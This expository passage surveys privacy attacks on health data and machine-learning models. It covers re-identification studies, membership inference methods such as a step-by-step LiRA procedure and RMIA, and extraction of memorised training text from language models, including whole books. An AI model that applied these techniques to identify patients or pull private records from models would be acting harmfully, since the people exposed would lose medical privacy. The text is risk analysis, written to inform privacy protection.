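Many agencies have released far more detailed records without requiring any minimum group size. Washington State sold a file of all 648,384 hospital stays from 2011 for $50. It omitted names but listed each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Sweeney (2013), in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, collected 2011 newspaper stories about people hospitalized, mostly after traffic accidents, and looked up their ZIP codes and birth dates in public records.

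Of the 81 people in her sample, 35 (43%) matched exactly one hospital record. A reporter reached eight of them by phone, and all eight confirmed the match. Ten of the 35 records contained details such as drug dependency or venereal disease. People whose accidents make the news are easier to find than most patients, so the 43% rate doesn't apply to the average patient. But an employer who knows when and why an employee was in hospital has about as much information as the news stories contained.

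Washington could sell such a file because HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover state collections. For hospitals and insurers, the law offers a fixed rule called Safe Harbor, which the US health department explains in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). The publisher must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and social security numbers, and must not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. The publisher may keep only the year of a date and the first three digits of a ZIP code, and those digits only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

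Safe Harbor is easy to apply because nobody has to count records that look alike, but without that count it can't guarantee a minimum group size. For the twelve patients, it would remove the district but leave birth year, sex and diagnosis, so every row would still be unique, including Vera's. In a large national file, a far smaller share of people would be unique. El Emam and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.04% of the US population for Safe Harbor data.

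Such estimates depend on which attributes an attacker knows. In August 2016 the Australian health department published medical and pharmaceutical bills from 1984 to 2014 for 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people. It encrypted the patients' numbers, removed some rare events and shifted every date by up to two weeks. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) showed that ordinary events were enough to single people out. They treated two mothers as alike if they were born in the same year and their children's birth dates were within four weeks of each other. More than 55,000 women had no match. If the department had shifted dates by up to 90 days, more than 9,000 would still have had no match, and the dates would have been too inaccurate for many studies of pregnancy.

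Removing exact dates would not have protected everyone either. Among mothers in one older age range, the woman's birth year and the year she gave birth, both of which Safe Harbor allows, were enough to identify a single record.

Culnane and colleagues also tried to find particular people, using 43 queries built from facts in news stories and Wikipedia pages, such as the births of politicians' children and footballers' operations. Seven queries returned a unique match, and the team judged three or four of these to be correct. National billing statistics from the Department of Human Services helped to show that an earlier match, for a senator who had been tested for tuberculosis, was false. They listed four such tests for his age range in his state at that time, where most months had none or one. The health department had taken the file offline in September 2016, after the team decrypted the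 doctors' numbers. According to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), the privacy regulator nevertheless concluded that patients were "not reasonably identifiable".

### How often a match is right

An attacker who finds a match in a sample can't be sure that it is the right person. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, showed how to calculate that uncertainty. If a random person has probability p of sharing all the known attributes, and the population has n people, the chance that nobody else shares them is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Their statistical model estimates p from a sample by learning how common each value is and how the attributes go together. They tested it on 210 populations built from census and survey data. When the model was trained on 1% samples and gave a person more than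 a 95% chance of being unique, that person was not unique about one time in fifteen.

They applied it to a 1997 case in which Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, using his birth date, sex and ZIP code. The model gives a 58% chance that nobody else shared all three. Someone who picks at random among two or three matching people will sometimes be right, which raises the chance that Sweeney had the right record to 77%. If the data had also shown that he had five children, that chance would have been 99.8%. With fifteen demographic attributes, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique.

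Few attackers know fifteen such facts about a stranger, and with fewer facts, whether someone is unique depends heavily on where they live. In *A method for managing re-identification risk from small geographic areas in Canada*, El Emam, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that nobody was unique by age group and sex in a postal area of about 6,200 people. In an area of 100 people, 94.7% were unique by age group, disability, income, marital status and schooling.

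Defenders of de-identification point to how rarely attacks have succeeded on properly prepared data. According to the summary in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) found only six attacks on health data in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. Most of the re-identified data had not met any existing standard. In the one health dataset that had, the success rate was 0.00013, or about one person in 7,700. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later disclosed in a correction that all four of them consult on de-identification and that El Emam founded the company Privacy Analytics.

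The review came out before the Washington and Australian attacks, but both fit its pattern because both files were more detailed than Safe Harbor allows. Cohen offers the EdX file as a counterexample, since experts prepared it under the education privacy law and documented their methods. These findings are compatible because an attacker who tries to match a whole file on a few demographic attributes will rarely succeed, while one who knows the dates of a particular person's operations has a much better chance. The average rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to patients with a curious employer or a public profile.

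### Records that contain free text

Clinical notes have no fixed columns, so an agency cannot list their quasi-identifiers in advance. Until recently, the notes were partly protected because reading thousands of texts for clues took too long. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether language models remove this obstacle in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed names and links, and gave a summary of each person's posts to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile.

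In a larger test, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 forum accounts. At a setting where 99% of the matches were right, the model found 45.1% of the people, while an older method that compares fixed attributes found 0.1%. People who link their forum account to their real name probably write less guardedly than people who want to stay anonymous, so these rates are likely too high for the average user. They also tested the model on interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The model appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from what they said about their research.

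The study did not include attacks on health records, and most patients' medical histories are not on the web. But a doctor's note may mention a patient's job, family or accident, and a model can search for all of these at once.

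## How membership inference works on statistics and on models

The rules for tables depend on how many people each figure is based on, and the rules for records depend on how many rows look alike. Genetic studies publish statistics that satisfy any rule of this kind but can still reveal who took part. Human DNA varies between people at millions of positions, and most of these have only two common variants, which we can call A and B. A study of a disease typically compares thousands of patients with healthy people and publishes the frequency of variant A among the patients at several hundred thousand positions. Each frequency is an average over all the patients, and until 2008 geneticists generally assumed that nobody could pick out an individual from these averages.

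### Finding a person in averages

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that this assumption was wrong. They were working on the forensic problem of determining whether a particular person's DNA is present in a mixture from many people. A mixture and a table of frequencies are alike for this purpose because both give only the average over a group. The test needs the person's own DNA profile, the frequencies in the group, and the frequencies in a reference population of the same ancestry.

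Everyone has two copies of each position, so the frequency of variant A in one person, Y, is 0, 0.5 or 1. Let M be its frequency in the group and Pop its frequency in the reference population. For every position the test computes

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

and adds up the results. D is positive if the person is closer to the group than to the reference population at that position. For someone outside the group, positive and negative values roughly cancel. Someone in the group has pulled every M slightly towards their own Y, so their sum keeps growing as the test adds positions.

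Suppose the study has 1,000 patients and variant A has a frequency of 0.3 at every position. One patient shifts each frequency towards their own by 0.0003 on average. Chance differences between the study and the population are about 0.01, some 35 times as large, so a single position is useless as evidence. Over 50,000 positions, the shifts add up to about 15, while the chance differences partly cancel and typically add up to only about 2.3. This calculation is somewhat optimistic because it treats the reference frequencies as exact and the positions as independent, although neighbouring positions tend to be inherited together.

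The team tested the method on real mixtures of DNA from people whose profiles were publicly available. In mixtures of more than 40 people, it identified everyone present and flagged nobody else, even when each person had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures it also flagged parents and children of the people present, so an attacker may be able to use a relative's profile instead of the person's own. Homer and colleagues concluded that summary statistics "do not mask identity". The group behind such statistics often consists of patients with one disease, so finding someone in it can reveal their diagnosis.

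The result depends on the reference population. If the patients are mostly of Finnish descent and the reference population is mostly Italian, any Finn will be closer to the patients, whether or not they took part. Homer's team corrected for small differences in ancestry, but an attacker with a badly chosen reference would wrongly identify many people as participants.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, reacted in 2008 by moving summary results from open to controlled access, where researchers have to apply for them. Ten years later it reopened them for most studies. In the agency's announcement, *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, Green (2018) explains that journals and other databases had gone on publishing such results, and that NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used them to find a participant, apart from research meant to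 show it was possible. Stakeholders still wanted extra protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits. The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence of safety, because an insurer or employer who identified participants this way would have no reason to announce it.

NIH (2025) has since proposed new rules for controlled data that list genomic summary results as an example of data that typically need no controls. It is stricter about models for now. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), generative models trained on controlled genomic data and their parameters count as derivatives of that data, so researchers may share them only with collaborators who also have approval. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence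 Tools* (2025), the agency called this restriction a temporary pause and asked for ways to limit leakage, including leakage through membership inference.

### From averages to a model's loss

A predictive model is not a table of frequencies, but anyone who can run it can enter a person's details and see the probability p that it assigns to the person's true outcome. The loss, −log p, is the usual measure of how badly the model fits a record. If a cancer model gives Vera, the young woman with leukaemia, a probability of 0.95 for leukaemia, the loss on her record is 0.05, and if it gives 0.12, the loss is 2.1. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss is a hint that a record was among them. The simplest attack flags every record whose loss is below a fixed threshold.

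In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this attack on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They trained it on 25,000 photographs, held back another 25,000, and used standard methods to limit memorisation. The model sorted 92% of new photographs correctly. When half the candidates were members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most certain, only 48% were members, slightly fewer than the 50% expected from guessing.

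This is because some photographs are easy to classify. Any competent model recognises an ordinary picture of an aeroplane, whether or not it was trained on that picture. The 1% of photographs with the highest loss, however, were all non-members, so the attack was good at identifying photographs that had not been in the training data but useless for identifying those that had.

Accuracy hides this because it counts correct guesses about members and non-members equally and averages over everyone. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone.

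They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of outsiders that it flags by mistake. The attacker moves the threshold until the false positive rate is, say, 0.1%, and the evaluator counts how many members are still flagged. At that rate, the loss attack on the photograph model flagged no members.

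### Comparing with models that never had the record

The loss attack has no measure of what to expect if the person had not taken part, which Homer's team got from the reference population. The direct way to get one for a model is to train it again without the record. Long, Bindschaedler and Gunter (2017) did this in *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy*. They scored each record by the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which removing it changed any predicted probability. A model's score was that of its most exposed record, and they proposed that nobody should publish a classifier with a score above 1, a factor of about 2.7. If removing Vera's record lowered the probability of leukaemia from 0.95 to 0.12, the probabilities of the other diagnoses together would rise from 0.05 to 0.88. At least one of them would then rise by a factor of 17.6 or more, for a score of at least about 2.9.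 In the paper's experiments, attacks were almost always more than 90% accurate when the score was above 4, and never more than 66.5% accurate for any individual when it was below 0.5.

An agency can retrain its model in this way, but an outsider doesn't have the other training records. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues developed, gets around this by using similar data:

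1. Collect records like those in the training data and train many reference models, half of them with Vera's record and half without it.
2. Read off the probability p that each reference model gives to Vera's true diagnosis, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from the models trained with her record and another to the values from the models trained without it. Each curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
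4. Compute the same value for the published model, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

The conversion in the second step spreads out probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near 1. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. The converted values also follow a normal curve more closely.

Suppose the converted values for Vera average 3 with her record, with a standard deviation of 1, and −2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The published model gives her a probability of 0.95 for leukaemia, which converts to 2.94. That value is about 340 times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not. Karl's lung cancer is typical for men of his age in his district, so his averages might be 3.1 with his record and 2.9 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the published model also gives him 0.95, the ratio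 is about 0.99, which is almost no evidence either way. The loss attack would treat Vera and Karl the same, because the model gives both diagnoses the same probability.

Comparing likelihoods finds at least as many members as any other test with the same false positive rate, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. LiRA only approximates this ideal test, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes those numbers are normally distributed. At low false positive rates, it still found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

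The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the attacker must train new reference models with the record for every new person. An offline version uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can reuse them for any number of people. According to *RecPS* (2025), a paper on the privacy of recommender systems, the offline version takes less computation and is slightly less accurate.

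*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced an attack called RMIA that needs even less computation. The attacker divides the probability that the published model gives to Vera's true diagnosis by the average probability from a few reference models. With the numbers above, this ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.12, or about 8. The attacker then computes the same ratio for many random people who were not in the training data. Most will have a ratio close to 1, since the published model fits them no better than the reference models do. Vera's score is the share of these people whose ratio is below hers.

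This makes the false positive rate easy to control. An outsider is another random person, and would beat 99.9% of the others only about one time in a thousand, so an attacker who flags only people with a score above 99.9% has a false positive rate of about 0.1%. In a test on photographs in 100 categories, with a single reference model and no false positives allowed, RMIA identified about ten times as many members as LiRA.

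The attacks on statistics and on models differ mainly in what the attacker measures and what they compare it with:

| Attack | Measured for the person | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Homer's test | Distance from the group's frequencies | Distance from a reference population's frequencies |
| Loss threshold | Loss on the person's record | The same fixed threshold for everyone |
| LiRA | Scaled probability of the true outcome | The same value in models trained with and without the record |
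| RMIA | Probability of the true outcome, relative to reference models | The same ratio for random people outside the data |

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) treats membership inference in general as a test of whether an attacker can tell a release made with a person's data from one made without it. That is also the criterion for deciding whether an inference about Vera comes from her own record or from a general pattern. The test is the same whether the release is a frequency table or a file of model weights.

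### What the weights add

All three attacks on models use only the model's answers. Someone who has the weights could also study them directly, for example by calculating how each weight would change if training continued on Vera's record. In 2019 Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, this would not improve the attack.

They treat training as a random draw in which the chance of ending up with weights θ is proportional to exp(−L/T). Here L is the total loss over all training records, and T sets how much randomness there is. Adding a record x to the training data adds its own loss, ℓ(θ, x), to the total. The likelihood ratio is then

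P(θ with x) / P(θ without x) = exp(−ℓ(θ, x)/T) / average of exp(−ℓ(θ′, x)/T)

where the average runs over the weights θ′ that training without x could produce. The published weights appear only in the numerator, and only through the loss on x. Anyone who can compute that loss has all the evidence that the weights contain about x. The denominator describes how well models fit x when they have never had it, which is why the threshold has to differ from one record to the next. If T is 1, exp(−ℓ) is simply the probability p, and the ratio for Vera is again 0.95 divided by her average without the record, much like the ratio in RMIA.

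Actual training takes a limited number of small steps and does not draw weights from this distribution, so weights could still reveal more than outputs in practice, despite the proof. Experiments so far suggest that they don't reveal much more about membership. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes attacks that use only outputs as nearly as effective as attacks that use the weights, because the final loss is the strongest single predictor. This result does not cover the recovery of a record's contents.

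Publishing weights still makes the attack easier. Anyone who has the weights can run the model as often as they like and see exact probabilities, whereas a query service can limit the number of queries or return only the most likely diagnosis. Brännvall and colleagues note that withholding the probabilities reduces the risk but does not remove it, since some attacks work with labels alone.

### Large language models

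For a language model the record is a text, and the loss measures how well the model predicts each successive word. Most studies find that membership inference barely works on large models trained on text from the whole web, because the training data is enormous and the model trains on each text only a few times. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues tested whether weak attacks were the reason. They trained enough reference models to run LiRA on language models with up to a billion weights, and found that it worked, but with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings.

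Some earlier attacks seemed to do better because of how researchers had chosen the test texts. If all the members are articles from before a certain date and all the non-members are later ones, a program can separate them by looking for recent names and events. It doesn't need to use the model, so its success isn't evidence of what the model retained. Homer's test has the same weakness if the reference population differs in ancestry from the study participants. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) attributes much of the apparent success against large pretrained models to such differences between members and non-members.

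Their own results concern fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller collection of texts, often in several passes. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with the original, which is often public, so the attacker doesn't have to train reference models. It considers only the words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Even for these words, fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the correct word if the text was in the training data. The score is the sum of the increases in probability divided by the sum of the decreases.

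They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on encyclopedia text and tested the attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, all drawn from the same source. It identified 66.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 14.0% at 0.1%. On news articles, the attack identified 82.6% of members at the 1% rate after training that changed all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% after LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs less computation. For Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, it identified 99.0% after full training and 17.6% after LoRA. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own documents therefore cannot rely on the reassuring results for models trained on the whole web.

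### How often a flag is right

A true positive rate and a false positive rate do not yet tell an attacker how far to trust a flag. That also depends on how many of the candidates are members. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and apply it to 100,000 people:

| Members among the candidates | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
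|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Most studies test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) that the lower rows are closer to real threats. In their example, a hospital trains a model on patients it admitted during an epidemic, and the candidates are all the city's residents.

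The attack flags members 50 times as often as outsiders, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 50. If 1% of the candidates are members, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 50:99. Homer and colleagues had already proposed combining a likelihood ratio with prior odds this way for DNA evidence.

This is why a low false positive rate matters in practice. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack on the model fine-tuned on encyclopedia text flags members about 66 times as often as non-members, and at a 0.1% rate, 140 times as often. If 1% of the candidates are members, lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 40% to 59%, although the attack finds far fewer members.

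The threshold sets only the minimum strength of the evidence, and the evidence is much stronger for some people. Vera's likelihood ratio of 340 would raise a 1% chance of membership to 77%. Attackers also rarely choose their targets at random. A neighbour who has seen Vera enter a cancer clinic may think there is a 50% chance that she is in the register, and the same ratio would raise that to 99.7%.

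### What membership means in a register

Whether a positive result matters depends on who was eligible for the data. Being in a cancer register reveals a diagnosis, while being in a register of the whole population reveals nothing new. Positive results are also less reliable for rare diseases. If an attacker tests the whole population, few of the people tested are members, so most positive results will be false. An attacker who already suspects a particular person does not have this problem.

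All these attacks require the attacker to have the record, including the outcome that the model predicts. This limits the danger considerably, because someone who needs Vera's diagnosis to run the test doesn't learn from the result that she has leukaemia. To get around this, Domingo-Ferrer describes running the test once for every possible diagnosis to see which version of the record fits. This would also work for a whole-population register, where everyone knows who is included but the contents of each record are secret. The attacker still has to know everything else in the record, though. This is easy for a model that uses only birth year, sex and district, but hardly any outsider could do it for a model trained on decades of dated hospital visits.

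He also recommends training on a sample. For a disease register, this mainly protects people outside the register, because absence from the training data no longer shows that someone doesn't have the disease. An attack that correctly finds someone in the sample still reveals that they have the disease. His other recommendation, a mix of diagnoses among similar records, cannot hide that everyone in a cancer register has had cancer.

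### Whether the threat is real

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that such attacks are a weak threat and that developers sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily to prevent them. They set out five conditions that an attack must meet all at once, and checked 13 influential attacks, which researchers had tried on 61 combinations of attack and dataset:

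| Condition | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure potential | The data covers a whole population, similar records do not differ in the sensitive attribute, and the attacker's knowledge is plausible | None of the datasets covered a whole population |
| No overfitting | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data | Met in 10 of 37 combinations with enough information |
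| Competitive model | Accuracy is within 5% of the best known model | Met in 12 of 50 combinations with enough information |
| Reliability | Almost no false positives, and a precision of at least 95% if 10% of candidates are members | Met in 16 of 61 combinations |
| Affordable cost | Few additional models and few queries | 8 of 13 attacks had a high cost |

No attack met the last four conditions together. LiRA and RMIA were reliable on most datasets, but the models they attacked were usually overfitted or out of date. An overfitted model fits its training data much better than new data, and these attacks detect that difference. An agency that takes a success rate from a paper on overfitted photograph classifiers will therefore misjudge the risk of its own model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success is closely linked to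 the ratio of the loss on new data to the loss on training data. According to Jebreel and colleagues, the same paper found that LiRA's effectiveness collapsed when developers took steps against overfitting, the attacker had to set thresholds using only reference models, and few candidates were members.

LiRA also needs records similar to the training data, and it makes more mistakes when the two differ. To attack a cancer register, an outsider would need detailed records of cancer patients from elsewhere, and few people outside medical research have them.

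The conclusion that the threat is weak in general depends partly on how strict the conditions are. In one of the tests that Jebreel's team reviewed, RMIA attacked a photograph classifier that was 92.4% accurate and, by the team's definition, not overfitted. It identified 2.13% of the training records with no false positives. The test fails the team's condition on competitive models because the best known classifier is 99.5% accurate. It also fails the condition on the resources an attack uses, since RMIA needed several reference models and many queries. If the records were medical, the people in that 2.13% would still be exposed. Hospitals often use models that perform well below the best, and small models take little computing to imitate. Delphi-2M, the disease model trained on British volunteers, has only 2.2 million weights, so a university group could probably train dozens of similar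 ones.

The condition on disclosure potential rests on what Jebreel's team call a paradox, that membership is either deniable or already known. Disease registers are the exception, and the team in effect acknowledge this when they write that confirming membership in a dataset of HIV or cancer patients would expose a person's health status. They also require inferences to be nearly certain, though they concede that less certain ones may provide leads for further investigation. Such a lead may be enough for an employer choosing between applicants.

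The main reply to the sceptics is that an average can hide the people most at risk. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that the usual success rate is an average over all training records. In one of their examples, an attack identified 4% of the records overall at a low false positive rate. For the most exposed record, it detected 99.9% of the cases in which a model's training data had included that record. A developer who reported only the 4% would have missed that one person had practically no protection. Such people tend to be outliers like Vera, whose records the model cannot predict from anyone else's.

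Jebreel and colleagues partly answer this by citing evidence that the records an attack flags change from one training run to the next, which they argue reduces confidence in any single result. But an agency publishes one set of weights, and a person exposed by those weights is still exposed even if another run would have exposed someone else. The variation is mainly a problem for the agency, because testing one version of a model may not reveal who is at risk in the next.

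Both sides are right, but about different people. Membership inference tells an attacker almost nothing about someone like Karl in a large, well-trained model, and Aerni and colleagues do not dispute that most records are hard to identify. For someone like Vera it can be close to conclusive, if the attacker has her record and a reason to suspect it was in the training data. Jebreel's team warn that in healthcare even a 1% loss of accuracy can have serious consequences, particularly in diagnosing rare diseases. But patients with rare diseases are also likely to be the most exposed in the training data, so the average success rate of attacks is a poor basis for deciding how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

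## How training data is extracted from a model

In training-data extraction, the attacker recovers a record, or the missing part of one, from the model, whereas membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already.

A crude way to extract training data is to run a membership test on every possible record. Domingo-Ferrer notes that this would rebuild an entire table if the test works and the number of possible records is small. The twelve-patient register has only 1,600 possible records, from a hundred birth years, two sexes, two districts and four diagnoses, but the number grows quickly as records become more detailed. He compares the search to guessing an encryption key, which is infeasible at 64 bits, or about 18 billion billion possibilities. If all diseases were equally common, a list of eight diagnoses out of 1,000 diseases would amount to about 80 bits. Real medical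 histories are more predictable, but dates add further possibilities.

Extraction is practical when the attacker can use the model to narrow the search. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini showed that extraction can be reduced to membership inference (cited in Wang and Luan, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). The attacker has the model generate candidates, then tests which were probably in the training data.

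### Prompting a generative model

A generative model produces new data that resembles its training data. A language model does this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The attacker has the model write a large amount of text and looks for passages with unusually high probabilities. A high probability alone does not show that the model has stored a particular letter, because any model trained on hospital letters will give a high probability to common phrases such as "discharged in good condition". But a patient's telephone number cannot be predicted from other people's letters, so a model that gives every digit a probability close to 1 has almost certainly stored it.

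Carlini's team extracted hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, although its developer had trained it further to answer as an assistant.

Evaluators who have the training data can measure extraction more directly. They split a training text into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each, give the model the prefix, and check whether it reproduces the suffix exactly. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable next token, so each text gives a yes-or-no result. Carlini and others used this method in 2023 to compare language models of different sizes.

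Newer studies calculate the probability of the whole suffix by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Even if each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the suffix has a probability of only 0.5%, so a high value is hard to reach by chance. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The first choice of the open model Llama 1 13B was a slightly different wording, so the simple test found nothing. But the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, and the model would therefore print it about one time in seven. The probability of printing either the exact text or one of two nearly identical versions was at least 35.8%.

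Counting such near matches raised the share of Wikipedia passages that the team could extract from OLMo 2 32B, another open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%. This is the better measure for health data, since a hospital letter reproduced with a misplaced comma can still expose the patient. Barbero and Gu (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared texts by meaning. They found that open models readily reproduce data from the late stages of training, in which developers teach them skills such as following instructions. Matching by meaning catches reworded records, but makes it harder to tell memorised text from text the model could have written anyway.

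### Canaries and exposure

An evaluator often wants to know whether a model would reveal one particular kind of secret, such as a number. For this purpose Carlini and others introduced canaries in 2019. A canary is an artificial record that the developer inserts into the training data. Suppose a hospital adds an invented sentence, "Vera's access code is 4821", to its letters before training a model on them. There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. After training, the hospital computes the probability of the sentence with each of them and ranks the 10,000 versions from most to least probable. The canary's exposure is

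exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

Here the first term is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3.

| Rank of 4821 | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |

If the model has not memorised the canary, every rank is equally likely, so an exposure of 10 bits or more occurs by chance about one time in a thousand. If the code ranks first, anyone who can see the model's probabilities and knows the rest of the sentence can find it by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

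Domingo-Ferrer objects that random canaries are likely to be outliers, so tests that use them overstate a model's privacy risk. This is a fair point about the average record, but health-service numbers and phone numbers are about as unpredictable as a canary, and some patients are outliers too. Auditors also use canaries to check formal privacy guarantees.

### Text found in only a few documents

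Some text that can be extracted from a model is not private, such as a famous poem that appears in thousands of documents. In 2021 Carlini's team therefore proposed the term k-eidetic memorisation, after eidetic, or photographic, memory. A text is k-eidetically memorised if an attacker can extract it and it appears in at most k training documents. The worst case is k = 1, where the model reproduces text found in only one document.

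The k of eidetic memorisation resembles the k of k-anonymity in that a small value points to an individual. But an agency builds k-anonymity into a file before publishing it, and anyone can verify it by counting rows. Eidetic memorisation describes a leak that somebody has already found, so if nobody has found one, the agency still has no guarantee against leaks.

The two numbers also differ in what they count. In a register with one row per patient, k-anonymity counts people, whereas eidetic memorisation counts the training documents that contain a text. A hospital may have fifty letters about one patient, all with her address at the top. If a model trained on those letters reproduces the address, it has memorised text with k = 50, which looks harmless even though all fifty letters are about the same woman. For health data, the number of different patients behind a text is a better measure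 than the number of documents.

### Whole books from published weights

Researchers have recently studied extraction using books, which are at the centre of copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

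Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised some almost completely. Passages that it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 90.9% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author is among those suing Meta. Although the extraction rate was only about 0.6% for random passages from the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books, the model contains practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The team then gave the model the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue in steps of 50 tokens. It produced the entire 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original on a scale where 1 means identical.

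Training data can be extracted from a model even when its weights are private. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long, nearly word-for-word stretches of the same *Harry Potter* book from four commercial models that companies offered as query services. The longest stretch from each model ranged from 821 words for GPT-4.1 to 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates do not carry over to patient records, because people quote famous books all over the web, while a hospital letter may appear only once. But with patient records too, a low average can hide a few that the model contains in full.

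### Telling memorised text from likely text

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) object to much of the research on extraction because a model can produce a training text without having memorised it. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum, and a suitable prompt will make a language model output almost any string. Likewise, a model that completes Karl's record with "lung cancer" may only have learned that lung cancer is common among men of his age.

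The remedy is to run the same procedure on held-out text, which is comparable text that the model never saw in training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended.

| Length of the suffix | Reproduced from training passages | Expected from held-out passages |
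|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Prediction alone would therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions and almost none of the 50-token ones. The one held-out passage that the model reproduced at 50 tokens turned out to contain text from the training data.

The same comparison works for a single text, which the evaluator scores in the same way as a set of held-out texts. With 999 held-out texts and a tolerated error rate of one in a thousand, the text counts as memorised only if it scores higher than all 999. This also deals with misleading prompts. If a prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it, the held-out texts score just as high, so the text doesn't count as memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes a subtler version of the problem,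 in which a prompt contains a plot summary and the model can assemble short matches from it.

The test depends on having comparable held-out texts, just as Homer's DNA test depends on a reference population of the right ancestry. It can show that a text is in the weights but not that it is absent, because a different prompt might bring it out. Brännvall and colleagues note more generally that a failed attack on a model shows only that this particular attack found nothing.

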